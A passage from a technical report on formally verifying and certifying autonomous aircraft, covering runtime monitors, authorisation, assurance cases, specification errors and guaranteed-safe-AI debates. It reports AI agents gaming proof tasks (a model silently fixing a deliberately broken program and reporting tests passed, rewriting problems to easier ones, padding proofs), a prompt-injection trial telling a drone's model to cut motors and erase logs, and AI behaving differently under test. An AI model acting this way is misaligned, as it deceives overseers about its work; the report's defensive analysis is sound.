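The brakes and motors must also perform as the proof assumes. If the robot in the derivation accelerates when it is exactly 5.375 metres from the wall, and its brakes then deliver 3 metres per second squared instead of 4, it hits the wall at 2.5 metres per second. The monitor would detect that the robot was slowing down too gently, but it has nothing stronger than the brakes. An engineer can allow for this by using a pessimistic value of B in the formula, but the robot will then keep further away from everything.

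The fallback is the hardest part for a fixed-wing aircraft because the aircraft cannot stop, as a ground robot can. At 50 metres per second, a level turn with 30 degrees of bank has a radius of about 440 metres. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary has to begin its turn at least that far away, and the turn must not lead into a hill or another aircraft. The fallback also has to work without the part that failed. For example, circling a fixed point is a poor response to losing satellite navigation if the autopilot uses satellite navigation to find the point.

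The system must identify a usable fallback before a failure, because there may be none left if it starts looking afterward. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, the controller gives up some performance at each step to keep a safe escape available. In one simulation, the vehicle abandons a landing and flies into open space when its vision fails. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace an advance proof of the fallback. This let them use neural networks, which sometimes gave unsafe commands, to keep groups of simulated F-16s from colliding.

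These allowances add up. If the ground robot had to allow for people running at it at 10 metres per second, it would need almost 23 metres of clear space to accelerate, and it would hardly move in a busy street. Guardrails intervened fairly far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against the limit. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they considered the pilot's authority more important.

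A crew that finds a monitor too cautious may well turn it off and lose the protection it was proved to give. Designers can reduce this risk by proving that the monitor lets the vehicle reach its goal, as Bohrer and colleagues did for waypoints. They can also relax the rule temporarily. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Lin, Mitsch and colleagues let a learned controller break a long-term condition for a time as long as the vehicle is safe in the short term. Finally, designers can choose carefully what the off switch does. In the flight test that *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses, an engineer turns the neural network and its monitor on and off together, and a pilot takes over when they are off. This seems much better than a switch that turns off the monitor and leaves the network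 flying.

### What the command does and who gave it

A monitor judges what a command would do, whoever sent it, while the secure state machine checks only the sender's authority. Alice and Bob's aircraft needs both:

| Command | Authorised? | Safe? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob orders a release over the target | Yes | Yes | The payload releases |
| Bob orders a release outside the target area | Yes | No | The monitor blocks it |
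| The planner orders a release over the target | No | Yes | The state machine traps it |
| The planner sends a route into a mountain | Yes | No | The fallback takes over |
| An intruder sends a gentle turn towards an enemy airfield | No | Yes | The state machine discards it |

The last row resembles the hijacking of the HACMS quadcopter. An aircraft could fly to an enemy airfield and land there without breaking any physical limit, so a collision monitor would not intervene.

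*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), which describes drones that take commands from a language model, gives an example of each problem. In flight, a script commanded a target 30 metres outside the geofence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed. The server was checking the command's content, so the check would have worked regardless of who sent it. In another trial on a real drone, the researchers injected an instruction to cut the motors and erase the logs. The model refused, and the drone never armed. This is encouraging, but it was a single trial and relied on the model's judgement, whereas an authorisation check would not rely on that judgement.

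Combining the two checks changes the theorems. Chin's state machine executes an order if and only if it is authorised. With a monitor, the rule for a command c in state s becomes

the aircraft executes c ⟺ c is authorised and c is safe in s.

Bob therefore loses the guarantee that every valid order takes effect, and he should know which orders the monitor can refuse. The monitor should also run just before the action, because an order that was safe when it arrived may not be safe after ten seconds in the queue.

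The policy also has to authorise the fallback. Nobody orders the aircraft to turn away from the mountain, so a state machine that acts only on authorised commands would block the turn. The engineer has to make the monitor a principal with authority over that manoeuvre, and preferably over nothing else. The command to turn off the monitor is probably one of the most dangerous on the aircraft, and should need at least as much authority as a release.

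## Using a proof as evidence that a system is safe

Whoever decides whether Alice and Bob's aircraft is safe enough to fly needs to know how the theorems about its policy, code and monitors fit together with the test reports. Engineers usually explain this in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

### A short assurance case

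Suppose the claim is that, on missions of an agreed type, the payload releases only after Alice has approved the mission and Bob has ordered the release. The argument is that the policy authorises a release only in that case, that the controller follows the policy, that the compiled program does what the controller's design describes, and that nothing else on board can trigger the payload. The evidence might look like this:

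| What has to be true | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy authorises a release only after the approval and the order | HOL4 derivation, with countermodels for the other cases | Proof |
| The controller executes only authorised releases | Transition theorem and proofs about this controller's functions | Proof |
| The machine code behaves like the controller | CakeML compiler theorem | Proof |
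| Other software cannot alter the controller or reach the payload | seL4's integrity theorem and a check of the installed capabilities | Proof and inspection |
| The formulas express what Alice's superiors want | Review by people who command such missions | Inspection |
| The aircraft carries the software that the proofs describe | Signed measurement of the software before each flight | Inspection |
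| The processor and radio code match their models | Tests on the actual hardware | Tests |
| The latch opens only on the controller's signal | Bench and flight tests, including electrical faults | Tests |
| Only Bob can sign with Bob's key | Audit of key storage, and reports of lost keys | Inspection and monitoring in service |
| Alice is still in command | Up-to-date records on board | Monitoring in service |

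Call the assumptions that the proofs leave open A₁ to Aₙ. If the theorems are valid and fit together, an unauthorised release can happen only when at least one assumption is false, so

P(unauthorised release) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₙ is false).

This holds whether or not the assumptions are independent. Suppose the squadron estimates that someone has stolen a key on one mission in 10,000, and that at least one of the other assumptions fails on one in 100,000. The bound is then 11 in 100,000, and stolen keys account for 10 of those 11. Better key storage would therefore lower the bound much more than another year of proof work. The list of assumptions must also include that the prover had no bug that affected this proof and, where only an argument on paper connects HOL4 and Isabelle/HOL theorems, that the argument is correct.

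Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the failure rates required in civil aviation. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues) gives the typical limit for catastrophic failures as one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb used earlier for detectors, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. A proof can rule out design errors, but someone still has to estimate the risk of failure from other causes.

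Fisher and colleagues also point out that certification usually assumes engineers can identify a fixed list of hazards in advance, which may not be possible for an autonomous system. They suggest that the aircraft itself should check whether it is still within the limits the regulator certified it for. For example, if a sensor that should report 20 times a second drops to 10, the software can treat it as faulty and alert the operator. An assurance case is a good source of such checks because it already lists what must stay true.

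In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues show how proof and testing can support each other. They checked the decision-making program of a simulated uncrewed aircraft against 23 properties drawn from the Rules of the Air and interviews with experts on good flying. The program failed one requirement, so they traced the error and corrected it. To verify that the aircraft always stays 500 feet from an intruder, they needed a model that included distances and times, and they proposed using a flight simulator to assess that model's accuracy.

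### Whether the formulas mean what people intended

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on the software-testing tool Hypothesis, distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. HOL4 can prove that an implementation meets its specification. The fifth row of the table covers the step from what people want to the specification, which a 2026 audit suggests experts often get wrong.

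Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, examined CLEVER, a set of 161 short programming problems in Lean. Each problem has a description in English and a reference specification written by a person. An AI system has to write its own specification from the English, prove it equivalent to the reference, write a program, and prove that the program satisfies the reference. Sosso et al. used three AI agents and found that 80 of the 161 references were arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers reviewed and accepted every finding.

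The agents' own specifications were better:

| Agent | Valid specification at first attempt (of 161) | Valid specification in any attempt (of 161) | Valid specification and a program proved to meet it (of 157 feasible problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| OpenHands with Kimi K2.5 | 75.2% | 87.0% | 75.2% |

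Claude Code made mistakes in 10 of its first 161 specifications, and in only 2 after the auditors gave it general guidelines. These figures make the agents look slightly better than they are, because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, although the auditors inspected Claude's output. The problems are also much smaller than an aircraft's policy.

The most worrying result for safety is that trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed references. Claude Code proved programs correct against 34 of the others, and anyone who checked only whether the proof succeeded would have missed the flaws in those references.

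More than half of the flawed references expressed the intended idea incorrectly in Lean, and engineers could easily make the same errors in HOL4. The most common error was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". Suppose an engineer wants to assume that if a message releases the payload, then Bob sent it. With "and", the formula means that every message releases the payload and comes from Bob, which is false as soon as Bob sends a message to move the camera. If the engineer tried to prove this formula, the proof would fail, which would warn of the mistake. But using it as an assumption would let the proof succeed, and the theorem would not apply to any real mission.

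Another common error concerned the order in which Lean groups symbols. HOL4 reads

signed ∧ approved ∨ emergency

as "(signed and approved) or emergency", so in an emergency the rule would accept an unsigned order. The engineer may have meant "signed and (approved or emergency)".

Comparing two specifications does not always help. CLEVER counts specifications P and Q as equivalent if

for every program f, (P holds of f on every input) ⟺ (Q holds of f on every input).

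If no program can satisfy specification P or specification Q, both are false for every program f, so a theorem stating that they are equivalent is true whatever P and Q were supposed to mean. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Requiring a program that satisfies each specification would have excluded them.

### Proofs of an easier statement

An AI agent may also change the problem it was asked to prove. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warned other safety engineers that a language model sometimes rewrites a problem to make it easier to prove, without proving that the two versions are equivalent. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives an example from testing. An early version of Gemini was asked to write tests for a sorting program that had been deliberately broken. It corrected the program while copying it, tested the corrected copy and reported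 that it passed.

A large number of correct theorems can hide the same problem. *ProofVMM* (2026), a study of how to audit Lean proofs, describes a submission with 21 auxiliary theorems that Lean's kernel had accepted. None of them was a step towards the main result, which remained unproved. For the aircraft, an agent might prove twenty facts about message formats and leave open whether the planner can release the payload. An auditor should therefore start from the final theorem and work backwards through its dependencies.

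Jones prefers models that show their reasoning because he can see how they interpreted his question. That is useful, but comparing the final statement with the original is safer, since a model's account of its reasoning may be incomplete.

### Ways to check a specification

Miranda (2026) proposes in *Asking the Right Question* that the verifier check the answer and a person check the question. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds tools for this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme on mathematical assurance, Ammann explains that as proof becomes automatic, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions. Human review of these is necessary, but the audit of CLEVER shows that it is not enough. People wrote those 80 references, and each covered a single short function.

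Engineers can make a reviewer's job easier by listing specific runs that the specification must forbid and proving that it forbids them. For the payload, these should include a release that the planner orders, a release before Alice's approval, and a second release from a replayed order. Engineers should also prove that the specification allows Bob's ordinary, valid release, because a specification that forbids everything would pass the other checks.

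Mutation, a technique from software testing, finds gaps that nobody thought to list. Engineers deliberately damage the controller and see whether it still meets the specification. Take the payload rule from the start of the report, that each activation responds to an authenticated command from a principal with authority over the payload:

| Change to the controller | Does the rule still hold? | What this means |
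|---|---|---|
| It accepts the planner's key as Bob's | No | The rule catches the fault |
| It ignores whether Alice has approved | No | The rule catches the fault |
| It accepts the same order twice | Yes | The rule should allow only one release per order |
| It never releases the payload | Yes | The rule should also require valid orders to take effect |

The replayed order exposes a real weakness in a rule that looks complete.

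Engineers can mutate the specification too. If they delete the condition about Alice's approval, at least one of the forbidden runs should become acceptable. If none does, the list of forbidden runs needs another entry. They can also delete the assumptions one at a time and rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds without "Bob's key speaks for Bob", either the theorem does not depend on Bob's orders or the remaining assumptions contradict each other.

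Finally, engineers can run the model, because HOL4 can evaluate the state machine's functions on particular messages. They can feed it a day's recorded radio traffic and show the results to an operator. They can also give the same messages to the aircraft's software and look for differences. A co-author of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* made this kind of comparison between a model in the prover ACL2 and a widely used implementation of GossipSub, a protocol for spreading messages through a network. Running examples is often the quickest way to find errors in a model, though it cannot show that the model is correct.

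### The dispute over program proofs

Computer scientists have argued for decades about whether proofs of programs deserve the trust that people place in mathematical proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in their own work.
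2. Proofs about programs are long, shallow and dull, so nobody will treat them this way.
3. Without that process, a proof gives little reason for trust.
4. Proofs about programs therefore cannot make software trustworthy in the way that mathematical proofs make theorems trustworthy.

They added that the specifications of real programs are long and keep changing, so a user would learn little from a machine's report that a program was verified.

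The second premise is true of most proofs about aircraft software. Almost nobody will read the 18,700 lines of HOL4 behind the PROSPER hypervisor out of interest. The third premise is the weak one, because a proof checker examines every step, however dull, and human readers can concentrate on the checker, the definitions and the final statement. The social process still matters for those three. In the summer of 2026, for instance, outsiders found and publicised the bugs in Lean's kernel, and the developers fixed them quickly. The remark about specifications has held up best, since half of CLEVER's references were wrong.

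In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, an advocate of proofs for AI safety, blames the 1979 paper for setting computer science back by decades. This seems to overstate the paper's influence. Even three decades later, with much better tools, the proof of seL4's functional correctness took about 25 person-years, so cost alone would have discouraged most companies from attempting such proofs.

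James Fetzer, a philosopher, made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988):

1. A proof establishes what follows from its premises.
2. A running program is a physical process, and what it does depends on electronics, heat and wear.
3. Only observation can support claims about physical processes, and it never makes them certain.
4. No proof can therefore guarantee what a program will do on a physical machine.

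The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, wrote to the journal complaining that Fetzer had attacked a parody of verification, since researchers already knew that their proofs were about models. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the same gap between a model and the world exists throughout applied mathematics. Engineers sensibly calculate the loads on a bridge even though nobody can prove that the physical bridge will stand.

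Fetzer's conclusion is correct, but it only rules out certainty. His critics were right that careful researchers did not claim certainty, as Avra Cohn's warning about the VIPER chip soon showed. Others did claim it, and some still do, as in the 2019 survey's promise of "100% accuracy". In practice, a proof is valuable when the theorem's assumptions are better supported than the claim it replaces. Billions of processors have executed additions correctly, whereas a new payload controller has no track record. A proof that reduces trust in the controller to trust in the processor's additions is therefore very valuable, even though both kinds of trust rest on observation. It is worth much more than a proof that reduces trust in the controller to the assumption that "the camera never misses a pedestrian".

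### Guaranteed safe AI

The same dispute has returned on a larger scale. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that developers of powerful AI systems should have to provide quantitative guarantees of safety. A guarantee would have three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable;
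- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification in the world model.

These correspond to M, P and the proof in a theorem about an aircraft. The guarantee can be a proof that nothing ever goes wrong, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes reliable with enough computation. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot replace such guarantees, partly because a system might recognise a test and behave differently in use. They also note that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had tested it for months.

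Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), replies that no engineered system in the physical world has a guarantee as strong as advocates of formal verification want. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but only against faults in the code. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He also argues that the worst threats from AI involve human bodies and minds, and that nobody can model these precisely or even collect the data needed to start. He expects AI to become dangerous before it can help enough with the modelling.

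Dickson writes that advocates mostly expect to guarantee failure rates of zero, but the definition by Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allows probabilities, as Nora Ammann points out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She adds that an imprecise model can still be useful if it is a sound over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything the real system might do, and perhaps more. The altitude controller's proof used this kind of model. It assumed that the wind never exceeded 2 metres per second, rather than predicting its speed.

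It is hard to make a model broad enough to cover what really happens but narrow enough to be useful. In the earlier examples, the simulated car's model was too narrow, and on a fast course the car moved outside it about two-thirds of the time. The robot's model was too broad, because it includes people running at the robot, which then needs almost 23 metres of clear space before it can accelerate. Ammann accepts that the approach suits well-understood systems such as electrical grids, and does not recommend it for chatbots.

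Some of the disagreement disappears when the claim is narrow enough. Dickson doubts that anyone could prove that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything harmful, because that would require simulating the human body. Omohundro answers that he and Max Tegmark never proposed this. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would establish that the machine makes nothing else. This is an access-control property, much like the rule for Bob's payload, and engineers know how to prove it. Biologists would still have to judge whether the board chose the list well.

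In a reply to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the proposal "vaporware", meaning a product that exists only in announcements, and asked for a demonstration. He also thought that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them, as the physics test on the VeriPhy robot did.

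Developments since then support both sides. General AI models have improved faster than ARIA expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine learning because ordinary models would soon have many of the same abilities. At least for small programs, the audit of CLEVER also weakens Dickson's prediction that AI would help with proofs but not with specifications. There is much less evidence that AI can produce sound models of physical or social systems.

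Meanwhile, the programme has become more modest. It originally aimed, in part, for a consensus that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", programs that check a proof before allowing an action. By May 2026 Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This would be useful and seems achievable given the record of the HACMS aircraft, but it would not show that a gatekeeper can contain a very capable AI system.

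Few people on either side expect proofs about the internals of such a system. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, by a formal methods researcher, calls this approach a "nonstarter" because such proofs would take too many resources for anything close to a state-of-the-art model. Ammann and Omohundro would instead check the system's proposed actions, as the monitors in the previous section do for a vehicle.

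Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposed combining the proof with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. Her 2026 plan still lists the question as needing further work. On the aircraft, a signed measurement of the software addresses part of the problem, but it does not show whether a technician has wired the latch to a second switch.

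### What regulators accept

Certification is a legal rather than a scientific judgement. Fisher and colleagues explain in their paper on self-certifying systems that a certificate means an independent body considers the risk acceptable under the rules, not that the system is safe. The rules for proofs about ordinary software are fairly settled, but those for machine learning are still being developed.

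Civil aviation has had a standard for formal methods, DO-333, since 2011. It supplements DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises both in advisory circular AC 20-115D. DO-333 lets a manufacturer use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. The manufacturer must use a notation with an exact meaning, justify every assumption, and show that the method never reports that a property holds when it does not. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer also needs evidence that the compiled program preserves the property. CakeML's theorem would help provide that evidence. Some testing on the real computer is still required. Airbus had already replaced some unit tests with proofs while developing the A380, so regulators have experience of this kind of evidence. HOL4 proofs could fit these rules, but the manufacturer would have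 to justify relying on HOL4 itself.

DO-178C assumes that engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement, which makes little sense for the numbers in a neural network. A joint committee of SAE International, an American standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides from that August, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. A manufacturer should check that the final text is available and that the regulator has accepted it, because a standard does not count towards certification until then.

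Several gaps would remain even with the standard in force. EUROCAE's *WG-114* schedules a report on information security for the end of 2026 and one on reinforcement learning for June 2027. Both topics matter for an aircraft that an enemy may attack and that learned to fly by trial and error. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the European regulator was moving towards separate requirements for different uses of AI.

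These civil rules do not automatically apply to armed military aircraft. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous verification, realistic testing and safeguards against interference by unauthorised people. Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive does not require machine-checked proofs or specify how much weight to give them.

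If Bob chooses each target and orders each release, the aircraft probably does not need that senior review. A HOL4 proof would be good evidence that nothing, including the planner, can release the payload without his order. But the directive is about judgement, and an order with Bob's signature does not show that he exercised any. The proof would be just as valid if he approved whatever target the camera's network suggested after looking at it for a few seconds. To find out whether he can exercise judgement, the Air Force would have to test Bob and his screen together, under the time pressure of a mission.
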